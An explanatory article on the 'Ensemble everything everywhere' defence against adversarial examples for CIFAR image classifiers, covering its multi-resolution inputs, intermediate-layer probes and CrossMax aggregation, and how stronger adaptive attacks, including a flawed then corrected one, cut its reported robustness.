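# "Ensemble Everything Everywhere": Stanislav Fort's multi-resolution defence against adversarial examples

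## What are adversarial examples, and how is resistance to them measured?

Ensemble everything everywhere is a method for making image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them but a person would not. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed it in August 2024 in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their classifier takes in each image at several resolutions at once and combines the predictions of its intermediate layers. They reported that it still labelled about 72% of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard test, and about 48% on the harder CIFAR-100. The figures drew attention because the leading robust models relied on adversarial training, the computationally demanding practice of training a model on attacked images, and this classifier did not.

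### The attacker and the perturbation bound

An image classifier assigns a label based on pixel values. An attacker can switch that label to one they choose by making a small, well-chosen change to the pixels, while the picture looks the same to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described this weakness in 2013. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that it affects small and large networks alike, and that an image made to fool one network often fools others but has no comparable effect on people.

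Research on defences usually assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture, its weights and any added defence. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's answers. The white-box assumption is harsh, but a defence that depends on secrecy offers little protection once its details leak.

"Slightly" also needs a number. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, so 3,072 values in all. The usual perturbation bound, written L∞ = 8/255, lets no value change by more than 8 steps out of 255:

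maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, with ε = 8/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

A red value of 120 can therefore become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0. There is no separate limit on the total change, so all 3,072 values can change by the maximum allowed at once.

The bound is an imperfect stand-in for "a person would not be fooled". In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model and showed them to people. From this small study they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is about 90%, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. A perfect score within the bound is therefore the wrong target, because a model could only reach it by giving some images labels that people would reject.

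### How an attack uses gradients

Training a network means computing its loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and then nudging the weights in the direction that lowers it. An attacker turns the procedure round. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves the pixels so that the loss goes up. In its single-step form, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the attack is

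x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y)),

where f is the classifier and y the correct label. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps its direction. A pixel value with a gradient of +0.002 goes up by 8 steps, and one with a gradient of −0.5 goes down by 8 steps. Since the bound applies to each value separately, the attacker saves nothing by moving any of them less. To a first approximation the loss rises by

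ε · Σᵢ |∂loss/∂xᵢ|,

a sum of 3,072 terms, none of them negative. This is how changes too small to notice can add up to a wrong label.

The approximation holds only close to the starting image, because the gradient changes as the pixels move. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues brought to this problem in 2017, takes many smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

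xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(xᵗ), y)) ).

Here α is the step size, often 2/255, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the bound back to its edge. If the gradient keeps pushing the red value of 120 upwards, it moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. PGD commonly starts from a random point within the bound, and an attacker can restart it from several such points in case one run gets stuck.

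### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, which makes it much harder. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a given attack alters them within the perturbation bound. An ordinary network listed on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.0% robust accuracy.

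Robust accuracy under a given attack is an upper limit on true robustness, which is the share of images for which no permitted change produces an error. Nobody can measure true robustness by trying every change, because a typical pixel value has 17 possible settings and the number of permitted versions of a single image therefore has nearly 3,800 digits. An attack tries a tiny selection of them, and if it fails, the image counts as robust even if some other change would have worked. A better attack can only lower the measured figure.

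Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high robustness score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the score alone does not distinguish them. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a small demonstration with 50 images and one adversarially trained model. The model's robust accuracy was 58% under a simple PGD attack. Two stronger variants of PGD lowered it to 52%, a difference of three images.

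Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to stop researchers from testing their own defences with weak attacks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and a black-box search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 list, all with clean accuracy of about 89% or more, score between 0.00% and 1.35% under AutoAttack.

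RobustBench ranks models on this common test but also records the best known robust accuracy, which may come from a different attack. These results apply only to the kinds of change tested. In the demonstration by Croce and colleagues, three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8% on images with heavy artificial fog, while an ordinary network scored 74.4%. Adversarial training does help on average, however, across the full set of such corruptions.

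### Adversarial training and the current leaders

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In place of the loss on the original image, it minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of that image:

min over weights θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over permitted δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, and ordinary training then performs the outer minimisation. This method has raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.04%, for the 2018 entry by Madry and colleagues, to above 70%.

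Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a training iteration with the usual ten PGD steps takes nine times as much as a normal one. Their best model trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images in the task are only 32 pixels wide. They estimated that matching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

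Clean accuracy also falls. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of matching architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Many of those matches were approximate. With exact matches only, the losses were 7.9 and 14.0 points, so the CIFAR-100 figure in particular depends on which models are compared.

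At the start of April 2026, a 2024 model from Bartoldson and colleagues still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and a 2023 model from Zekai Wang and colleagues still led RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a different type of network, the vision transformer, and scored higher than both leaders under AutoAttack, but their results are not on the leaderboards. The table also includes MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a robust model after training.

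| Test (L∞ = 8/255) | Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | not on the leaderboard |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
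| CIFAR-100 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | not on the leaderboard |

The 48% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported on CIFAR-100 would be clearly ahead of these figures even in 2026, and they reached it without the ninefold overhead. But MeanSparse's results are a reason for caution. Under AutoAttack alone, it beats the leader on both tests, and Bunzel, who ranks by AutoAttack, names it the most robust CIFAR-10 model, but it loses its lead on both tests under a stronger attack.

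### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

When a defence looks more robust than it is, the usual cause is gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients mislead the attacker. Masking is easy to produce, as an artificial example shows. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose a developer multiplies every logit by 1,000. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier gives every image the same label as before, and every adversarial example still works. But the top class now gets a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1. For a correctly classified image, the loss and its gradient both become 0. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to change the image, and the sign of 0 is 0, so it leaves the image as it was and measured robust accuracy rises sharply.

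An attacker who has read the code can undo this by dividing the logits by 1,000. This is a simple adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence under test. A more common kind handles a component that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real component when computing the prediction and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This technique produced the lower MeanSparse figures. Sometimes repeating standard attacks is enough. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but repeated restarts of the black-box search and one more PGD run cut that to 7.40%.

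Randomness causes a related problem. Some defences add fresh noise to the image, or shift it about, each time they classify it. The attacker then computes a gradient for one draw of the noise, and the next classification uses another draw, for which that gradient may point the wrong way. Successive PGD steps partly cancel out. Expectation over transformation, a technique that Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned against randomised defences in 2018, has the attacker average the gradient over many draws r₁, …, r_K:

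∇ₓ E_r[loss(f(x; r), y)] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ loss(f(x; rₖ), y).

The average points towards changes that raise the loss on most draws. Its random error shrinks with the square root of K, so using a hundred draws cuts the error to a tenth of what a single draw gives, but every step then needs a hundred gradient computations.

The correction can be large. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes classifiers that use the internal features of an image-generating model and add random noise when they run, with no adversarial training. One configuration had a reported robust accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) averaged gradients over the noise, and the figure fell to 17.3%.

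RobustBench avoids the problem by accepting only models that have generally nonzero gradients, make predictions without randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify. Its maintainers say that defences outside these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules would exclude Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence because it adds random noise to its inputs, so its AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness than the scores in the table.

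Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that every empirical defence other than adversarial training has eventually been broken. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences whose creators had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Besides adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues list two approaches, both of which come with guarantees. Certification computes a provable lower limit on a model's robustness. Randomised smoothing combines predictions on many noisy copies of an image, often about a thousand, and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. A defence that was robust after a single pass through an ordinary network, without adversarial training, would have been a fourth approach.

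## How does the defence work?

The defence modifies an ordinary image classifier by replacing the input image with a stack of copies, adding small classifiers to the intermediate layers, and combining those classifiers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

### One image at four resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan keep one copy of the image at its full 32 × 32 pixels, shrink three others to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarge the small ones back to 32 × 32 and stack all four:

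X̄ = stack of rescale₃₂(rescale_r(X)) for r = 32, 16, 8, 4,

where rescale_r resizes an image to r × r pixels. With three colour channels per copy, the network's input grows from 3 channels to 12. The four sizes are an arbitrary choice, and the pair did not search for a better set. Representing an image at several scales is an old idea, which Burt and Adelson introduced in 1983 as the image pyramid.

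Each copy also gets random disturbances. The code adds noise to the small version and again at full size, shifts the copy by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, changes the contrast a little, and moves the colours slightly towards or away from grey. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give the strength of the noise as 0.1 in one passage and 0.2 in another, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the perturbation bound. The disturbances are random at test time as well as in training.

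The low-resolution copies weaken fine-grained noise. Each cell of the 4 × 4 copy represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels. Suppose the shrinking step averages each block. If an attacker raises half of the 64 values by 8 steps and lowers the other half by 8, the average doesn't change. To move it by the full 8 steps, the attacker has to shift all 64 values in the same direction, which produces a broad lighter or darker patch. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as reducing the number of dimensions the attacker can effectively use. But the stack still includes the full-size copy, which preserves fine noise, so the low-resolution copies can help only if training leads the network to rely on them.

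The network receives four altered versions of a picture at once and gives a single answer for all of them. Training on altered images is common, but a network normally receives only one altered version of a picture in each pass through the training set. In the published tests, the four-version input alone raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 40%.

The design imitates human eye movements. Its random shifts correspond to microsaccades, small involuntary jumps of roughly 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The eye can resolve about 1 arcminute at the centre of the visual field, so even the smallest jump shifts the picture on the retina by more than the finest visible detail. The mixture of resolutions and colour changes corresponds to saccades, larger movements that carry an object between the sharp centre of vision and the edges, where resolution and colour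 sensitivity are lower.

Microsaccades are usually explained as a way to refresh the light-sensitive cells and stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision robust. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* draws on the same biology. It suggests that networks are vulnerable because they process an image passively and all at once, and it outlines a system that switches between fixation points. The analogy is looser for the multi-resolution classifier, because it receives all four views in a single pass, while an eye collects its views one after another.

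### Predictions from the intermediate layers

The main experiments use ResNet152, a widely used image network. Networks like it process a picture in stages. Early layers respond to edges, later ones to textures and simple patterns, and the last ones to parts of objects and whole objects. Normally only the final stage produces a prediction.

To get predictions from the other stages, Fort and Lakshminarayanan freeze the trained network and attach a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer. If h_l(X) is the list of activations in layer l, its probe computes

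z_l = W_l · h_l(X) + b_l,

which gives one logit for each class. Training the probe adjusts only W_l and b_l. The probe can therefore pick up information that the layer already holds in a simple form, but it cannot process the image much further. The full version of the defence reads from 54 layers, according to Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. (The 152 in the network's name is a finer count, of every layer with weights.) A combination of such predictions from one network is a self-ensemble.

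An experiment supports reading from so many layers. When an attacker alters a picture of a car until the network labels it a tortoise, the intermediate layers might contain traces of a shell and legs, or they might still contain wheels and doors. To find out which, Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran 128 attacks at 8/255, each aimed at a particular wrong class, against the final output of a ResNet152 with probes trained on CIFAR-10. On unmodified images, the probes became more accurate from layer to layer. On attacked images, they were only slightly less accurate except in the very last layers, the only ones where the average probability of the attacker's chosen class rose.

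They then aimed attacks at individual probes at layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to 0 each time, but most of the remaining damage was in nearby layers. Attacks on early layers left the middle and late layers largely intact, and attacks on middle or late layers were similarly confined. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough division of the network into early, middle and late layers and call the effect adversarial layer decorrelation. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports a compatible pattern, in which the features of an attacked image drift gradually from the correct class to the wrong one. Its proposed method first tries to detect attacked images, then classifies them by an equal-weight vote among selected middle layers.

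There is a gap between these findings and a defence. An attack on the final layer follows the gradient of the final layer's loss, and nothing in that calculation rewards it for changing layer 20. That layer 20 survives shows that fooling one layer does not fool the others by accident. It does not show that no perturbation within the bound fools all the layers together. An attacker who knows about the probes can add up their losses,

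Σ_l loss(z_l, y),

and follow the gradient of the sum. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own results give no layer that such an attacker would have to leave alone, since every layer they attacked directly fell to 0. The joint attack ought to be harder, because the same 3,072 pixel values have to serve every layer at once. How much harder is something only an attack on the whole combination can tell.

The paper reports such a test on a ResNet152 and a vision transformer, with probes at each layer. The final layer alone lost its robust accuracy at a bound of around 3/255, and so did the average of all the probes' logits. When CrossMax combined the same probes, some robust accuracy remained at 5/255. The decorrelation therefore gave some robustness against this attack, but only when the predictions were combined with CrossMax instead of averaged, and at a bound well below the standard 8/255.

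### Combining predictions with CrossMax

The usual way to combine several predictors is to average their logits. An attacker can exploit this because one extreme logit from a single predictor can dominate the average. Using the highest logit for each class would make the attack even easier.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their alternative from the Vickrey auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. In the ensemble, each predictor is treated as a bidder and its score for a class as a bid. The ensemble can then score the class by the second-highest bid, or more generally the k-th highest, so a single absurdly high bid has no direct effect. As the attacker pushes scores up, the predictor that supplies the k-th highest bid can also change, so the attacker may have to target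 a different predictor. The auction's incentive to bid honestly has no counterpart here, since layers have no interests.

CrossMax adds two subtractions before it picks a bid. Let z_{n,c} be the logit that predictor n gives to class c. Then:

1. Subtract each predictor's maximum: a_{n,c} = z_{n,c} − max_j z_{n,j}, where j runs over the classes.
2. Subtract each class's maximum: b_{n,c} = a_{n,c} − max_m a_{m,c}, where m runs over the predictors.
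3. Score each class by the median of b_{n,c} over the predictors, or by the k-th highest value.

Step 1 makes the predictors' scores comparable. Adding 100 to all of one predictor's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, but could change which predictor's score is the median. After step 1, every predictor's top class has a score of 0, and the other classes' scores show how far they are below it.

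Suppose three layers give logits for dog, cat and car, and an attack has pushed one of them strongly towards car:

| | Logits (dog, cat, car) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (4, 2, 1) | (0, −2, −3) | (0, −1, −3) |
| Layer B | (3, 2, 0) | (0, −1, −3) | (0, 0, −3) |
| Attacked layer | (2, 1, 12) | (−10, −11, 0) | (−10, −10, 0) |
| Combined | mean: (3, 1.67, 4.33) | | median: (0, −1, −3) |

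The mean picks car, by 4.33 to 3. CrossMax picks dog.

The median of the raw logits would also have picked dog here, with a median of 3 against 2 and 1 for the other classes. The subtraction in step 2 is there to make a class win through consistent support across layers. Suppose the attacker raises layer B's logit for cat from 2 to 3. Cat's best score after step 1 rises from −1 to 0, and because step 2 measures the other layers against that higher score, cat's median falls from −1 to −2. Fooling one layer has made the attacker's class less likely to win, and it stays less likely until the attacker fools more layers.

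The order of the subtractions also matters. With the original logits, subtracting each class's maximum first and then each predictor's maximum gives dog −1, cat 0 and car −11, so cat wins even though no layer ranked it first.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked the steps in two ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. For one they trained ten ResNet18 models, a smaller relative of ResNet152, on CIFAR-10, combined them by the median and attacked the ensemble at 4/255, half the usual bound. The other used a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble that had also had some light adversarial training. The figures are robust accuracies:

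| Subtractions | Ten models, median | Self-ensemble, second-highest score | Self-ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 46.88% | 40.62% |
| Per predictor only | 4% | 46.88% | 48.44% |
| Per class only | 0% | 1.56% | 0.00% |
| Per class, then per predictor | 0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Per predictor, then per class (CrossMax) | 22% | 57.81% | 39.06% |

For the ten separate models, almost all the robustness depends on having both subtractions in the right order. The self-ensemble depends on them less. It keeps 46.88% robust accuracy with no subtractions, and CrossMax adds 11 points. All its percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a sample of 64 or 128 images, so those 11 points probably come from 7 or 14 images. The per-class subtraction does harm when the mean is the last step. An ablation like this also cannot rule out gradient masking, which takes stronger attacks to detect.

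Fort and Lakshminarayanan also report that CrossMax made the ten-model ensemble 17 times as robust as standard ensembling did. They give the perturbation size for this gain as 6/255 in a figure caption and 8/255 in the main text. The ratio means little at 8/255, because they report that the standard ensemble's accuracy under attack is about 0% there.

The median suits ten models of similar quality, but early layers are much less accurate than later ones, so a median over 54 intermediate layers would depend heavily on weak predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore generally use the third-highest score for self-ensembles, though the ablation used the second-highest. Using the third-highest score makes an attack easier, because a class that three layers rank first gets 0, the best possible score, whatever the other 51 layers predict. If three layers rank dog first and three others rank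 car first, the two classes tie, and the published algorithm has no step for breaking ties. Complete agreement also causes a tie. If all three layers in the example gave (4, 2, 1), the two subtractions would leave only zeros. CrossMax measures how evenly the predictors support a class and discards much of the information about how strongly they support it.

### The training recipe

Fort and Lakshminarayanan start with a ResNet152 already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replace its first layer with a randomly initialised one that accepts 12 channels, and its last layer with one that has 10 or 100 outputs. They enlarge each channel to 224 × 224 pixels, the network's standard input size, and train all the weights on ordinary labelled CIFAR images. They report the length of this training as 20 epochs (passes through the training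 set) in one place and as 10 epochs followed by 3 more at a tenth of the learning rate in another, both of which are short. They then freeze the network and train each probe for one epoch.

The defence depends critically on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The best value Fort and Lakshminarayanan found was about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, though they do not establish why a small rate matters. At higher rates the network could still reach good clean accuracy, but it gained little robustness. Robust accuracy also peaked early in training and then declined. Networks with the same clean accuracy can therefore differ greatly in robust accuracy, so a developer cannot choose the learning rate or the stopping point by clean accuracy alone. Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured robust accuracy in these runs on only 128 test images, which gives a sampling error of around 4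 percentage points, so the general trend is more reliable than the exact optimum.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used CrossMax to combine not just layers but also checkpoints (copies of the same network saved after each of the last three epochs) and self-ensembles from three separate training runs. The three-run version, which produced the headline figures, consists of three large networks, each with its own set of probes. An optional stage fine-tunes on images attacked with the single-step gradient method at 8/255, a form of adversarial training that takes little compute.

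They describe the main results as needing no extra data. This is true of the fine-tuning stage, but the network arrives with everything it learned from ImageNet. To check that pretraining was not the whole explanation, they trained a ResNet18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, with the same kind of input and probes. This run needed one more ingredient, mixup, which blends pairs of training images:

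(1 − p)X + pX′, with p drawn at random between 0 and ½.

Mixup increased robustness only when combined with multi-resolution inputs. The resulting self-ensemble was also robust under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 76.94%, compared with 87.14% for the pretrained ResNet152 version.

Fort's released code is a quick demonstration, and Fort describes the 54-layer model as significantly stronger. The difference matters for independent tests of the defence. In the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) used the released code to study self-ensembles with noise during training. Jabary found the approach promising but concluded that "zero-cost robustness" remained out of reach without adversarial training.

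## How much of the reported robustness survives stronger attacks?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their ResNet152 models at the standard bound of 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised classifiers, which runs two forms of PGD in sequence. The table gives the robust accuracy they report as their result and, in the last column, the lower figure they list for the second attack.

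| Test | Version | Images | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | After second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-resolution input only | 128 | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three checkpoints | 128 | 91.06% | 67.97% | 59.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-ensemble | 128 | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three self-ensembles | 128 | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three self-ensembles, light adversarial training | 128 | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% |
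| CIFAR-100 | Multi-resolution input only | 128 | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | Three checkpoints | 128 | 66.63% | 47.66% | 37.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-ensemble | 512 | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | Three self-ensembles | 512 | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Three self-ensembles, light adversarial training | 512 | 61.17% | 51.28% | 43.04% |

Without adversarial training, the defence's reported robustness roughly matched the CIFAR-10 leader's 73.71% and beat the CIFAR-100 leader's 42.67% by more than 5 points.

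The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images and have a standard error of about 4 points, so a result of 71.88% is compatible with a true value from about 64% to 80%. Even the adversarially trained version's 78.13% is only a little more than one standard error above the leader. The main CIFAR-100 results use 512 images, which reduces the standard error to just over 2 points.

In the checkpoint rows, CrossMax combines checkpoints from consecutive epochs without using their intermediate layers. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 68%, and on CIFAR-100 it did as well as three full self-ensembles. The gain is odd because the checkpoints are nearly identical and should share most of their weaknesses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also call it somewhat surprising.

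### Two ways to count a success

The last two columns differ by up to 20 points, probably because the defence uses randomness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan define adversarial accuracy as the network's accuracy when it is given the attacked images again. A deterministic network would repeat its answers, but theirs draws new noise and shifts each time, so it can correctly label an image that it mislabelled during the attack.

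If an attacked image fools the classifier on 60% of draws, AutoAttack will probably count it as a success for the attacker, because it searches for any permitted image that the classifier gets wrong. But the image still has a 40% chance of counting as robust when it goes through the network again. The last column appears to be AutoAttack's own running count. It is never higher than the figure for the first attack, as expected if the second attack is run only on the images that survived the first.

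The higher figure favours the defence, though there is a case for using it. AutoAttack tries each image so many times that a noisy classifier will get some images wrong by chance, while a deployed classifier may classify an attacked image only once. But an attacker with only one attempt would want an image that fools the classifier on nearly every draw, and AutoAttack isn't designed to keep searching for one.

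The counting rule matters most for CIFAR-100. Leaderboard models are deterministic, so they score the same under either rule. For the three self-ensembles, the reported 48.16% is 5.5 points above the leader, but the 37.32% in the last column is more than 5 points below it. With light adversarial training, the lower figure is 43.04%, about level with the leader. So the claim to beat the best CIFAR-100 model by a clear margin depends on the counting rule, even without a stronger attack.

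### Signs of gradient masking

Both attacks behind these figures rely on gradients. The randomised version of AutoAttack leaves out the black-box search, the only component that would still work if the gradients were misleading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used all four standard attacks during development. They ran the randomised version only at the end, without tuning their models against it, which was a fair use of a benchmark but not an adaptive attack.

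Their argument against gradient masking rests on the self-ensemble ablation described earlier. Picking the second-highest score for each class might block gradients, because most predictors have no direct influence on the result. If blocked gradients were the source of the robustness, using a plain mean instead should make the robustness collapse. Robust accuracy fell by nearly 19 points, to 39.06%, but did not collapse.

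This is reasonable evidence that the selection step doesn't account for all the measured robustness, but it leaves a lot unresolved. The fall is large, and the random disturbances, another possible source of masking, were present in every version. The model had also had some adversarial training, which gives real robustness on its own. Each version was also attacked separately. A more telling test is to compute an attack on the version with the mean and try the same images on the version with CrossMax.

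That test is likely to matter because CrossMax's second subtraction can cancel gradients. For each class, it subtracts the score of the predictor most favourable to that class from every predictor's score. The gradient of the result is therefore the difference between two predictors' gradients, which cancel if a change to the image affects both predictors in the same way.

In the three-layer example from the account of CrossMax, suppose the attacker finds a change that raises the logit for cat by 0.5 in all three layers. The mean logit for cat rises from 1.67 to 2.17, so an attack on the mean would make progress. CrossMax's score for cat stays at −1, because the amount it subtracts also rises by 0.5. Until cat overtakes the top class in one of the layers, an attacker who follows CrossMax's gradient gets no signal from this change, even though it moves every layer towards the wrong answer.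 The cancellation should be strongest when the predictors are nearly identical, which would help to explain the surprising gain from three checkpoints.

Keller Jordan, in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, ran the more telling test on CrossMax alone, using ten separately trained models without the multi-resolution input or the intermediate layers. The test produced two batches of attacked images:

| PGD attack computed on | Accuracy of CrossMax ensemble | Accuracy of standard ensemble |
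|---|---|---|
| CrossMax ensemble | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Standard ensemble | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The attack on CrossMax produced images that rarely fooled either ensemble, while the attack on the standard ensemble produced images that fooled both almost every time. Images that defeat CrossMax therefore exist, but PGD failed to find them when it followed CrossMax's own gradients. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used a stronger form of PGD, and Jordan suggests that it partly overcame the masking, which would explain why they measured a much lower accuracy than 77.8%. Either way, the result undercuts the claim that CrossMax makes a set of fragile models robust. It does not show how robust the complete defence is, since the multi-resolution network could add robustness of its own.

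For the complete defence, the evidence comes from Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who published *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) three months after the original paper. They found three signs of masking:

- The loss surface around an image was spiky. On a surface like that, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short step away.
- The attack did badly on a test of its own strength. The test slightly modifies a network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the bound, and a sound attack should then find one every time. The pass rate was 60%.
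- Attacks worked better when computed on a copy of the model that averages the layers' predictions. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well by attacking it directly, so the advantage of the copy implies that the direct gradients are misleading.

The third finding is consistent with Jordan's and bears most directly on the reported figures, because it shows misclassifications that the standard attack missed. The other two are reasons to distrust a high score, but they don't show what the correct score would be.

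### The faulty attack and its correction

Zhang and colleagues then built an adaptive attack. In the first version of their paper, from November 2024, they reported that it reduced robust accuracy to about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. If correct, these figures would have meant that almost none of the defence's reported robustness survived.

Fort tried to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the perturbation, got inconsistent results, and then examined the critics' private code. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within a round it worked properly, clipping every pixel value to within 8 steps of where that round had started. But each new round started from the previous round's output, and the code measured the 8 steps from there instead of from the original image. In symbols, the code enforced

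maxᵢ |xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾| ≤ 8/255

for each round k, which only guarantees a total change of at most 8k/255 after k rounds.

In Fort's replication, the largest change to a pixel was about 15.8 steps after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160, enough to turn a pixel value of 120 into anything from 0 to 255. One of the critics' attacked images, reproduced by Fort, has plainly visible changes of about 83 steps. Misclassifying such an image is not a failure of the kind of robustness the benchmark measures.

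Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged it two days later as "an unfortunate mistake". Fort published an account of the error in January 2025. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had meanwhile presented the original paper as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

In February 2025 the critics issued a corrected version under a new title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Schlarmann and AutoAttack's creators, Croce and Hein, joined as authors. The corrected attack reduces the defence's robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

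As Zhang and colleagues strengthened their attack, the model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.8% to 54.0%, 32.6%, 27.5% and finally 11.3%. Their techniques included the transfer from the averaged copy and an attack from a comment titled "Robustness evaluation seems invalid" on OpenReview, a site where researchers discuss submitted papers. The figures for the steps before the faulty rounds are the same in both versions, so the error did not affect them.

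The mistake seriously weakened the claim that the defence had no robustness left, but did much less damage to the claim that the original evaluation was too weak. On CIFAR-10, the first version had reported a drop of about 58 points, which the correction reduced by about 7. The remaining 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100 are more than an ordinary network keeps, but the CIFAR-10 figure is about a quarter of what the 2018 model by Madry and colleagues achieves, and the CIFAR-100 figure is about a third of the leader's score. A better attack could lower both again.

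### Did the critics attack the right model?

Fort also objects that the critics trained their models with the released demonstration code and did not test the stronger 54-layer version. He reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% for that version on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks that respect the bound, and says that some of the successful attacks also changed what people saw.

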